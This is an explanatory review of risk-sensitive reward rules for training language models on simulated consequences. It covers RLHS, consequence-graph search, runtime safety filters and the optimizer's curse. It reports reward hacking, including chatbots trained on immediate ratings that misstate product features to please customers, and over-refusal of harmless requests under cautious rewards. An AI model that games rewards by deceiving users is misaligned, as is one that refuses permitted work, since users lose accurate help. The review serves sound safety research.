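# Pessimistic and Risk-Sensitive Rewards from Uncertain Predictions of Consequences

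## How a predicted consequence becomes a training reward

Pessimistic and risk-sensitive rewards are scores for training a language model that count an uncertain prediction for less than its average value. They apply when developers grade an answer by what would happen if somebody acted on it, such as by buying the product it recommends, running the command it proposes, or taking the dose it suggests. Trying out every answer in the real world would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so a second model predicts the results. Its predictions vary and some are wrong, but training requires one score per answer. Several formulas can produce that score, and they differ in how much weight they give a possible disaster.

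Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to make a language model answer as people would like. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. A developer first fine-tunes a language model on good example answers. The model then writes several responses to each of many prompts, people mark the ones they prefer, and the developer fits a *reward model* to those choices. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. In the last stage, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Researchers call the model being adjusted the *policy* because they treat it mathematically as a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

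The numbers have a definite meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, the probability that a judge prefers response y to response y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))),

where x is the prompt and r the score. A gap of 1 between two scores means a 73% chance that the judge picks the higher one. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, as *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that also estimate their own error, sets out. Only gaps enter the formula. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a reward model of this type has no natural zero, which is awkward for any rule that treats harm differently from benefit.

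A reward model only approximates what people want. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, describe the usual course of training against one: the measured score keeps climbing, while true quality improves for a time and then often falls. Raising the measured reward without improving the thing developers wanted to measure is *reward hacking*. The standard brake is the *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The policy then maximises its average reward minus β times that divergence, and Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the known solution:

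π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

The policy gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, so modest differences in score can reshape the policy. At β = 0.1, scoring 0.1 more than a rival multiplies a response's odds against that rival by 2.7, and scoring 0.7 more multiplies them by about 1,100.

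### From the text to its consequences

An ordinary reward model scores the text of a response. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this goes wrong when an answer's value depends on what the user does next, because a judge who rates the conversation immediately is relying on a forecast that the answer itself has shaped. In one example, a shopping assistant claims that two televisions have 8K resolution when neither does, and the customer leaves satisfied with the wrong television. The paper's remedy is to add a *consequence predictor*, a model of what would follow if somebody acted on the response. A language model simulates the outcome of the user's choice, and the judge then rates the conversation knowing that outcome. To measure how the user actually fared, the paper assigns a score: 0 if the user buys nothing, −1 if the product lacks what the user asked for, and otherwise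 the lowest price of an adequate product divided by the price paid. Paying 500 when 400 would have been enough therefore scores 0.8. Zero has a fixed meaning on this scale, unlike on a Bradley–Terry scale, where it is arbitrary.

A predictor can return rough labels instead of numbers. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to build a graph, level by level, of events that could follow from a piece of advice. Each event is labeled low, medium or high for likelihood and again for severity. The method ranks the events by these labels, keeps the top few, generates comments on behalf of the groups of people they would affect, and has the original model rewrite its advice in response. The rewritten answers then serve as the preferred examples in further training. Judgments about uncertainty enter before this training, through the labels, the ranking, and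 the stopping rule, which ends the search once every event on a level is labeled low for likelihood, so improbable chains of events are explored least.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a purer formal version in *OOD-MMSafe*, which studies models that take images as well as text. They add a final state to the mathematical description of a response, representing its physical or social consequence, and base the whole reward on that state. Their formula maps each finished response to exactly one consequence, so there is no spread of outcomes to average. This states the goal clearly, but in practice the same advice can lead to different consequences.

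The RLHF objective takes a single number, r(x, y), for each response, so a response's many possible consequences have to be reduced to one value. Training on pairs of answers has the same problem, since somebody still has to decide which of two sets of possible outcomes is better. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, call a function that reduces a random outcome to a real number a *risk measure*, which is the standard term.

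The default is the plain average, which Liang and colleagues set out to maximise. Its practical advantage is that training can score a single simulated outcome per response, because the averaging happens over thousands of updates. A formula that depends on the spread or the worst cases needs several outcomes for the same response at once, or a predictor that returns a whole distribution.

### What the spread is a spread of

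Papers on cautious training speak of "uncertainty" or "risk" for three different things.

*Outcome uncertainty* is chance in the world. The same response can lead to different results, so even a perfect predictor would report a range. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about the predictor. Researchers usually estimate it by separately training several predictors or reward models, called an *ensemble*, and measuring how much they disagree. *SENTINEL* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning with ensembles, explains that model uncertainty vanishes as the system learns its environment, while the risk from chance persists even with a correct model. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) makes the same distinction, since more data reduces only model uncertainty.

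The difference matters at scale. Suppose a chatbot recommends a supplement to a million people. If one person in ten reacts badly to it, about a hundred thousand people fall ill, and a perfect predictor would have forecast that. If the predictor instead gives a one-in-ten chance that the supplement poisons everybody, then either nobody falls ill or a million people do. The expected number of victims is the same, but in the second case a day of reading might show whether the supplement is poisonous, and little is lost by being cautious until then. In the first case, more reading would not improve the forecast.

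Rigter and colleagues deliberately combine uncertainty from chance with uncertainty from ignorance, because they want control policies trained on a fixed set of recorded data to be cautious about both. They draw each simulated outcome from the whole ensemble of models and show that, when all the distributions are normal, the variance from chance and the variance from disagreement among the models add. A standard deviation of 3 from chance and 4 from disagreement gives a total of 5, as does 4 from chance and 3 from disagreement, so a rule that uses only the total can't distinguish a dangerous action from an unfamiliar one.

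Penalising disagreement between models can do harm when disagreement is a poor measure of danger. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) had a simulated robot cross a ten-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot's planner compared candidate paths using learned models of its motion. With no penalty, 26% of runs ended in a collision. When Wang penalised paths on which the models disagreed, collisions rose to 30% at a low weight and 34% at a high one. A penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut them to 1%. The models disagreed where sensor readings were ambiguous or training data was thin, and this was only weakly correlated with closeness to a collision (about 0.1). The disagreement penalty therefore steered the robot into predictable places, some of which were narrow corridors with moving obstacles. The result is still a warning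 against treating disagreement as danger, though it comes from a workshop paper about a small simulation with no language model, and Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and the cost function jumps abruptly.

The remaining spread is across the responses or prompts in a training batch. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, score a batch of responses to many different prompts and train on the lowest-scoring share. Liu and colleagues draw several responses to the same prompt and train on the worst of those. The estimator in Chaudhary and colleagues' paper sets one cut-off for the whole batch, although Liu and colleagues describe that method as if it also worked prompt by prompt. The batch version therefore concentrates training on the hardest prompts, while the per-prompt version trains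 on the worst answers to every prompt, including easy ones. Both methods use one fixed score per response, so neither addresses how to score a response whose consequences vary.

### The aggregation rules

An *aggregation rule* is a formula that combines K predicted outcomes or scores, r₁ to r_K, into one reward. The arithmetic is the same whether the K numbers are simulated outcomes or the scores of K reward models.

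The mean adds the numbers and divides by K. The *lower confidence bound* subtracts k standard deviations from the mean; *RewardUQ* builds this bound from the spread of an ensemble. The *variance penalty* subtracts λ times the variance instead. If the scores double in size, the standard deviation doubles but the variance quadruples, so a λ tuned on one reward model may be far too large for another. The *worst-case rule* takes the lowest number. Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty on reward-model ensembles, and note that the worst-case rule can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

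*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average of the worst fraction α of the numbers. It equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the minimum as α shrinks. *Entropic risk* also runs between the mean and the minimum, but smoothly. It equals −β log of the average of exp(−r/β), which gives low numbers extra weight, and more as β shrinks. Hahami and colleagues use β both here and as the weight of the KL penalty. They note that the two have distinct roles but set them equal for simplicity. In *RewardUQ*, β is the width of the confidence bound, called k above.

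Last, an *asymmetric penalty* multiplies predicted harms by a factor greater than 1 before averaging. Because it applies to each outcome separately, it needs only one simulated outcome per response, as the mean does. But it requires a meaningful zero below which an outcome counts as harm, and Bradley–Terry scores don't have one.

### Two answers

Suppose the policy can give answer A or answer B to a question. The consequence predictor simulates ten outcomes of A, nine worth +1 and one worth −5. Answer B is worth +0.3 every time. The last column shows A again with the bad outcome missing from the simulation.

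| Rule | A | B | A without the −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Lower confidence bound (k = 1) | −1.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) | −1.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| CVaR (worst 20%) | −2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Worst case | −5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Entropic risk (β = 1) | −2.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Asymmetric penalty (harms × 3) | −0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |

A's ten outcomes are nine +1s and one −5, so their mean is (9 − 5)/10 = 0.4. Their sample standard deviation is 1.9, and their variance is 3.6. The worst 20% of outcomes are the −5 and one +1, which average −2. Tripling the harm changes the −5 to −15 and lowers the mean to (9 − 15)/10 = −0.6.

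A common definition of CVaR, the average of everything at or below the 20% cut-off, can give the wrong value when outcomes tie at the cut-off. Here nine outcomes tie at the cut-off of +1, so this definition averages all ten and gives 0.4, which is the ordinary mean and includes no caution. The optimisation formula that Liu and colleagues train with handles ties correctly and gives −2.

Only the plain mean ranks A above B. The averages differ by 0.1, so slight caution reverses the ranking. A harm multiplier above 1.2 is enough, as is a confidence bound with k above 0.05, CVaR over less than the worst 86% of outcomes, or entropic risk with β below about 18. The choice of reward has a large effect on the policy. With the KL weight at 0.1, the mean multiplies the odds of A against B by 2.7, while tripling harms divides them by about 8,000.

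The rules also differ in how they treat unusually good outcomes. Take an answer C with nine outcomes worth +0.3 and one worth +10. It is never worse than B and occasionally much better, yet the lower confidence bound scores it −1.8, because a standard deviation counts good surprises the same as bad ones. CVaR at 20% and the worst-case rule tie C with B, while entropic risk and the asymmetric penalty rank C first. Anyone worried about harm therefore has reason to distrust rules built on variance, at least where the possible outcomes are lopsided.

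Without A's bad outcome, the nine remaining outcomes are identical, so every rule gives A +1. There is no spread to subtract, the worst 20% is the same as the rest, and there is no harm to triple. If the first simulation was right, A is still worth 0.4 on average and still ends badly one time in ten. But A now beats B by 0.7 under every rule, and at the same KL weight its odds rise by a factor of about 1,100, far more than they did under the plain mean when the bad outcome was included.

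Sampled predictions can omit an outcome by chance (ten draws from a perfect predictor miss a one-in-ten harm about a third of the time) or because the predictor never represents it. Wen and colleagues give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. They paired 455 innocent-sounding questions with images that contained a hidden hazard, and Gemini-3-Pro failed to identify the risk in 29.7% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 34.5%. They selected cases on which leading models failed, so these rates overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, and the models were answering a user, not forecasting. Still, GPT-5.1's failure rate fell to 1.5% when the same questions were worded with open malice, which suggests that it mostly missed harms the wording hadn't hinted at.

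The example leaves two questions open. One is how much helpfulness is lost to caution. Suppose the −5 was the predictor's mistake and A is really worth +1 every time. Then every rule except the mean gives up 0.7 on this prompt for no benefit. If there were no B, a refusal worth a certain 0 would beat A under all of those rules, and a policy that generalized this preference broadly would refuse harmless requests or give them watered-down answers, which is *over-refusal*. How much helpfulness such rules sacrifice in practice depends on how often the predicted harms are real and how cautiously developers set k, λ, α or the harm multiplier.

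The other question concerns the *missed tail*, meaning rare, severe outcomes to which the predictor gives far too little probability or none. If a single predictor omits the −5, the rules cannot account for it. An ensemble might do better if at least one member includes the harm, or if the members disagree about A for some related reason. Whether that happens often enough to protect people depends on whether separately trained predictors miss the same outcomes.

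## Experiments that train language models on simulated consequences

Two projects from 2025 used one language model's predictions of consequences to produce training data for another. Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to a customer who follows a chatbot's advice. Sun and colleagues simulated how a piece of advice might play out across a society. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, calls such a predictor a *text world model*. It takes a situation and an action and returns a written description of the resulting situation. Its reliability depends heavily on the subject. The survey cites an accuracy of about 99% per step in structured environments such as ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Li, Wang and colleagues note that open-ended text rarely has a single correct next state to check a prediction against. Simulating a customer is close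 to the structured case, while simulating a society is far more open-ended.

### Judging advice after the outcome

Liang and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS. They built three simulated consultancies: an online shop, a restaurant guide and an adviser on online courses. Each scenario offers three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot sees the table of features, so the customer has to ask. Some entries read "not specified", so the chatbot sometimes lacks the answer too.

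To make one training example, Llama-3.1-70B plays a customer with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, who talks to the chatbots of two shops. After each conversation, the customer reasons about the options and buys A, B, C or nothing. The same model then generates the outcome, mainly whether the purchase met the requirement. Finally, the customer picks the shop with the better service, and that shop's conversation becomes the preferred one of the pair. In the comparison condition, which represents ordinary RLHF, the customer picks a shop before learning the outcome. An AI judge does the rating in both conditions, so any difference between the trained chatbots comes from whether the judge had seen the outcome.

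Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such pairs for each consultancy, held out 1,000 for validation, and trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on the rest with two methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy against a reward model fitted to the pairs, as in ordinary RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one.

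The argument for hindsight is about who holds the beliefs behind a rating. Write s for the true state of the world (here, what the televisions really offer) and U for how well the customer eventually fares. A judge who rates the conversation straight away is estimating

V_foresight = the average of U when s follows b_H,

where b_H is the customer's belief about s after talking to the chatbot. Hindsight substitutes the predictor's belief, P_W:

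V_hindsight = the average of U when s follows P_W.

A chatbot can raise V_foresight by lying, because a lie changes b_H, but lying cannot change P_W if the developer keeps the conversation out of the predictor's prompt. Liang and colleagues conclude that hindsight helps even when the predictor is inaccurate, because the chatbot has no incentive to distort errors that don't depend on its output.

That seems right about lying, but a chatbot can benefit from a predictor's error without distorting anything. If the predictor never simulates a certain harm, advice that causes the harm earns full reward. The paper's formal result doesn't address this problem, because it bounds only the error from stopping the simulation early and assumes the simulated steps are correct. It shows that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference in utility between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max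 − r_min) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, stopping after fifty steps leaves an error of at most 0.05.

In the shop, Llama-2-7B trained with ordinary RLHF, using PPO on immediate ratings, reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average utility was −0.71. No purchase can score below −1, so at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. With hindsight about the purchased item only, which the paper calls partial hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and utility rose to 0.18. Under DPO, partial hindsight raised utility from −0.51 to 0.18. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70B predictor with the chatbot's own 7B model, utility under PPO was still 0.12. The weaker predictor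 therefore produced most of the gain, although predicting the outcome in this setting is close to looking it up in a table.

They then tested Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios, and ten people used each version of the chatbot in each scenario.

| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
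| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who got honest answers were at first about as satisfied as those who got flattering ones. The gap of 0.05 is far smaller than the ratings' standard deviation of about 1, so in this setting the gain in utility came with almost no loss of satisfaction. Although the study had 200 participants, the comparison rests on ten scenarios because the chatbots' replies to customers' questions were generated in advance. The check on the AI judge is also small. In a separate study, its choice of shop matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%.

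Some of the benefit carried over to tests unrelated to shopping. On the hallucination tasks of TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, average accuracy was 0.44 for the untrained Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. With RLHS, the share of requests for private email addresses that the model refused rose from 0.62 to 0.71. Refusing is correct here, but Liang and colleagues don't report testing whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

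In one of their failure cases, the simulation left out a consequence. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) both had them, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight said only A qualified, and the customer bought it. The judge then saw that A had adjustable racks and had no reason to object, because partial hindsight doesn't cover the products the customer didn't buy. The training signal therefore didn't reflect the wasted $180, and training did nothing to discourage the omission. The same would happen if the unseen harm were serious.

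### What a comparison does to a disaster

RLHS also loses information that would matter for rare harms even if the predictor were perfect. Its stated goal is average utility, but it trains on choices between two conversations, and each choice records only which outcome was better, not by how much.

Suppose advice A leaves the customer with +1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −1,000 in the remaining one, while advice B always gives 0. The average for A is about −9. A judge compares one sampled outcome of each, choosing by the Bradley–Terry formula with utilities as the scores. The judge picks A 73% of the time when A goes well and never when it goes badly, so A wins 72.4% of all comparisons. A reward model that fits this win rate scores A about 0.96 above B. If A always gave +1, the gap would be 1, so the 1% chance of losing 1,000 lowers A's reward by only 0.04, and the same chance of losing a million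 would lower it by the same amount.

Discarding the size of a loss hardly matters in the shop, because utility stops at −1, but it would matter a great deal for medical or engineering advice. A cautious rule applied to the fitted reward afterwards couldn't recover that information. A developer who wants caution about severe outcomes has to score each simulated outcome numerically and aggregate the scores. Liang and colleagues have such a scale, but they use it only to measure how customers fared.

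### Searching for harm across a society

Sun and colleagues study consequences that nobody can look up. Their policy is an "uncensored" version of Vicuna, an open model, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini builds a graph of events that could follow from the policy's answer, working breadth-first so that it finishes each level before starting the next. Each event has a low, medium or high label for likelihood and for severity, and a time horizon of days, months or years. An event's likelihood is conditional on the events before it.

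The search also has a maximum depth. For each of the top K events in the ranking, a language model role-plays the groups that the event would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities. The prompt for the rewrite includes their concerns and a summary of the most critical events.

For training, Sun and colleagues took 12,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and used DPO to favour the rewritten answers. The loss for one pair is

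−log σ( β × [ log(P(R_w)/P_ref(R_w)) − log(P(R_l)/P_ref(R_l)) ] ),

where R_w is the preferred answer, R_l the other one, P and P_ref the probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and σ the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. They set β to 0.1. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the rewrite relative to that of the other answer. Severity appears nowhere in it. A rewrite that spares somebody an awkward meeting pulls on the policy as hard as one that prevents deaths.

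Most of the reported results come from before this training step, when the model revises its answer while responding to a prompt. GPT-4o judged pairs of answers, in alternating order, on 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of three safety benchmarks. The comparison methods were chain-of-thought (the model reasons before it answers), best-of-N (it samples several answers and keeps the best) and multi-agent debate (several copies criticise one another). The table shows the simulation method's wins, ties and losses in percent.

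| Policy model | Rival | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | Chain-of-thought | 95 / 4 / 1 | 83 / 8 / 9 | 61 / 11 / 28 |
| Vicuna-13B | Best-of-N | 95 / 3 / 2 | 77 / 10 / 13 | 52 / 17 / 31 |
| Vicuna-13B | Debate | 92 / 6 / 2 | 76 / 10 / 14 | 54 / 21 / 25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chain-of-thought | 99 / 0 / 1 | 71 / 6 / 23 | 55 / 4 / 41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Best-of-N | 99 / 1 / 0 | 62 / 20 / 18 | 52 / 9 / 39 |
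| GPT-4o-mini | Debate | 99 / 1 / 0 | 61 / 21 / 18 | 50 / 11 / 39 |

The advantage is large on AdvBench, where the harmful requests are short and blunt, and smaller on WildGuardMix, where some prompts hide the request in a long story that misleads the predictor. With 100 prompts per benchmark, 50 wins against 39 losses could easily be chance. After DPO training, the policy still won more often than it lost against models trained with two rival methods, Self-Refine and AI feedback, but Sun and colleagues report generally lower win rates and more ties, including 61% ties against Self-Refine on AdvBench. So the evidence that simulated consequences help a model revise an answer is stronger than the evidence that they help in training. All the tests are about safety, so they don't measure how often the trained policy answers harmless requests badly.

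A more direct test of foresight used 100 prompts, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that sound harmless but whose answers could do damage if acted on, in areas such as education, work and relationships. The simulation method outperformed the other methods by more than 20% at recognising these prompts. To produce the labels, a language model first proposed long-term consequences, and human annotators then checked its reasoning and added their own knowledge. The test therefore leans toward harms that a language model can name when asked, and is poorly suited to finding harms that language models overlook.

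The paper's most striking example reconstructs the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In the prompt, an engineering manager asks for software that detects an emissions test and temporarily changes how the engine runs. The first answer explained how to build it. GPT-4o-mini then predicted regulatory investigations and a public outcry, and the rewritten answer advised strongly against the plan. Sun and colleagues left out names and dates so that the model wouldn't recall the scandal, but the scheme is distinctive and the press covered it heavily. I read the case as evidence that a model can apply what it has probably read about a past disaster, which is useful but easier than foreseeing a new one.

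Predicting the consequences well doesn't guarantee a better answer, either. In another case, a user planning to rob a convenience store asked how long his cousin, the driver, should wait for him. The simulated feedback described the likely harms well, but the rewrite urged him to reconsider and then recommended keeping the cousin's wait as short as possible. Sun and colleagues suggest that the base model failed to use the feedback. Since the pipeline treats rewrites as the preferred answers, such a pair would train the policy toward the bad advice.

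They also sorted the errors they found in the predicted chains of events. 71.6% were causal (an event doesn't follow from the one before it), 16.2% logical, 5.4% temporal, 1.4% factual and 5.4% of other kinds. The percentages are consistent with a total of 74 errors. They are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often the predictions are wrong. They also leave out events that the predictor should have predicted but didn't.

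### How the search drops rare disasters

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't model the uncertainty in chains of events, and that precise probabilities for the steps are hard to get. The coarse labels it uses instead of probabilities are a particular problem for rare, severe outcomes.

Suppose a small water company asks whether it can test its supply less often, and the policy says yes. The predictor lists four events: the regulator asks questions (high likelihood, medium severity), customers complain (medium, medium), the company saves money (high, low), and contamination goes unnoticed and people die (low, high). The paper doesn't specify how the ranking combines the two labels. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3 and the ranking multiplies them, the events score 6, 4, 3 and 3. With K = 2, the ranking keeps only the regulator's questions and the complaints.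 Nobody comments on behalf of the people who would fall ill, and the rewrite probably adds a sentence about keeping customers informed. DPO then trains the policy to prefer that answer.

"High" severity is one level above "medium" whether it means a lawsuit or an epidemic, and "low" likelihood covers both one in ten and one in a million. An expected-harm calculation with numerical estimates might well rank the contamination first, but the labels are too coarse to show this.

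The stopping rule adds to the problem by ending the search when every event at a level is unlikely. The predictor then never writes down what those events would lead to, which may be where the severe harm lies. A single likely event, however unimportant, keeps the search going. The rule also treats chains unevenly, because each likelihood is conditional on the events before it. Four steps at even odds have a joint probability of 6%, yet each may count as medium, in which case the search follows them to the end. A single step with a probability of 5% that leads almost surely to catastrophe can stop the search at once. Sun and colleagues also tried a depth-first version, which follows one chain until it reaches an unlikely event and then backtracks. It gave similar win rates, but it also leaves the consequences of unlikely events unexplored.

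The ranking happens before any aggregation, so CVaR, the worst-case rule or a tripled penalty for harm would apply only to the events that the ranking kept. In the example, these are the questions and the complaints. A cautious developer would have to build caution into the search, for instance by reserving some of the K places for severe events regardless of likelihood.

### Screening actions instead of training on them

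Other developers use predicted consequences as a filter at run time. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, guard an agent that operates a computer. Before each action, a language model predicts its immediate and long-term effects and lists the safety policies they would violate. A fixed function turns that list into a risk score, and actions above a threshold go back to the agent with an explanation. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the share of runs that complied with policy rose from 87% to 99% and the share of completed tasks from 22% to 35%, although weaker predictors flagged reasonable exploration as dangerous and blocked too much. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, use a small recurrent network that returns "pass", "hold" or "block" in about 25 milliseconds. They set its thresholds on safe recordings to limit false alarms, but the false-alarm rate was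 3.7% on the benchmark they calibrated on and 29.4% on another. They also re-tested SafePred, which intervened in only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs across four benchmarks, a much less favorable result than its developers reported. A filter's error affects one action at a time, and a developer can replace the filter, whereas an error in a training reward changes the policy itself and remains after the predictor is removed.

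### The missing combination

Unlike filtering, training can also steer a model towards the predictor's mistakes. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the world model predicts too optimistically. This is the standard argument for pessimism, but neither training pipeline is pessimistic. RLHS optimises for the average outcome, and the event search favours likely events.

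A scenario in Liang and colleagues' paper shows what a cautious rule would change. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Set C has it and costs $1,438, while set B costs $1,010 and its resolution is not specified. Suppose the predictor gives B a probability p of having 8K. Recommending B is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, which averages 2p − 1. Recommending C is worth 1 if B lacks 8K and 1,010/1,438 = 0.70 if B has it, which averages about 1 − 0.3p. B has the higher average once p passes 87%, but it has the higher CVaR over the worst 20% of outcomes only once p passes 97%.

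Now suppose that B is the only television in the shop, and buying nothing is worth 0. Under the average, the chatbot recommends B when p is above 50%, but under CVaR it does so only when p is above 90%. At 80%, the cautious chatbot turns the customer away from a purchase worth 0.6 on average. This loss of helpfulness is large because buying the wrong television isn't much of a disaster.

A brief search found no 2026 work that applies a pessimistic or risk-sensitive rule directly to simulated consequences, though such work may exist. The experiment would need fairly few resources. It would draw several outcomes per response from a predictor like the one in RLHS, score them numerically, and compare training on the average with training on the worst share. The closest papers apply such rules to scores of text. Liu and colleagues train on the worst share of a policy's responses to one prompt.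 *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method that samples N candidate answers and picks the one with the highest lower confidence bound, which penalizes unusual answers, on which the reward model is least reliable. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) presents a worst-case rule for an ensemble of preference-trained models. Each model implies its own reward for a response, and the rule uses the lowest.

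The experimental evidence on cautious rewards for language models thus comes from reward models, and it applies to simulated consequences only by analogy. Both kinds of model make errors that a policy can learn to exploit. The analogy is weaker because reward model uncertainty is measured by disagreement within an ensemble, whose members learned different things from limited data. Both consequence pipelines use a single predictor, so they have no such disagreement to measure, and adding predictors might not produce much of it. Wang and colleagues point out that shared representations and data lead models to fail in the same ways, and the version of RLHS in which the chatbot's own model supplies the outcomes is especially exposed to this problem.

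## Theory: formulas for discounting an uncertain prediction

The average of a predictor's forecasts is a fair summary of one response, but training compares many responses and moves the policy towards those with the highest forecasts. Errors that would cancel across randomly chosen responses don't cancel across the ones selected this way. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study business decisions, named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It is the main reason to score an uncertain prediction below its average, and it also limits how much caution a developer can justify.

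### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose ten options are each worth exactly 0, and an analyst's estimate of each is unbiased, with a normally distributed random error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54, so an analyst who picks that option overestimates its value by about 1.54 on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for smaller sets: 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.03 for four. With thirty options the average overestimate is about 2, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about their paper. A language model has far more than thirty possible responses to a prompt.

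The proof takes one line. Let V be the estimates and μ the true values, let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

V_i − μ_i ≥ V_i − μ_j ≥ V_j − μ_j.

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than j, and the second because no estimate is higher than V_i. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate of j is unbiased, so the winner's average disappointment is at least zero. The argument doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

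The gap shrinks as the options' true values move apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected a mistake in their simulation of that case. It also shrinks when the options share their errors. For example, suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks an option with a high estimate. If the errors always match, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time, so it is unbiased. A predictor that overrates every response equally therefore doesn't change their ranking.

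*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, points out that the curse makes the estimate for the chosen option too optimistic, but the choice itself may still be right. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is the best bet, and subtracting the same amount from every estimate doesn't change the choice. Discounting changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment under the forum post gives an example. One box has an exact label of 50 gold coins. Nine other boxes have labels that may be off by up to 19, and the highest of those reads 60. All nine actually hold 45, so picking the box with the highest label yields 45 coins instead of 50.

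So a useful correction has to know how uncertain each response's forecast is. Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the true values, combines it with the estimates, and ranks the options by the resulting averages. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and an estimate V has error variance s², the corrected value is

m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + s²).

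With a prior mean of m = 0 and a prior standard deviation of τ = 0.5, an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.48, while an estimate of 0.8 with a standard error of 1 shrinks to 0.16, so the first now ranks higher. This adjustment removes the optimizer's curse entirely if the prior is right. Ben-Haim objects that nobody explains where the distributions come from. A company that has evaluated hundreds of similar projects can estimate a prior from them. A developer who wants to know how often a novel piece of advice ends in disaster has no such record, and the adjusted estimate then depends almost entirely on the chosen prior.

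### What subtracting an error bar guarantees

Pessimism doesn't need a prior. The best-known theorem comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything new. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) begins with a one-step problem, in which each action has an unknown average reward that the learner estimates from the data. The estimate is off by about 0.1 for an action that appears 100 times and by about 1 for an action that appears once. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will often pick one because it has so little data that its estimate is far too high. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation between the choice and the error, since both depend on the same data.

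Their fix is to subtract from each estimate V(a) an error bar Γ(a), wide enough that with high probability every true value lies within Γ(a) of its estimate. The learner then picks the action â with the highest V − Γ. If a* is the best action, the loss is

μ(a*) − μ(â) ≤ μ(a*) − [V(â) − Γ(â)] ≤ μ(a*) − [V(a*) − Γ(a*)] ≤ 2Γ(a*).

The first step holds because a lower bound is below the truth, the second because â has the highest lower bound, and the third because V(a*) is at most Γ(a*) below the truth. For problems with a sequence of decisions, the same argument bounds the loss by twice the sum of the error bars along the best policy's path.

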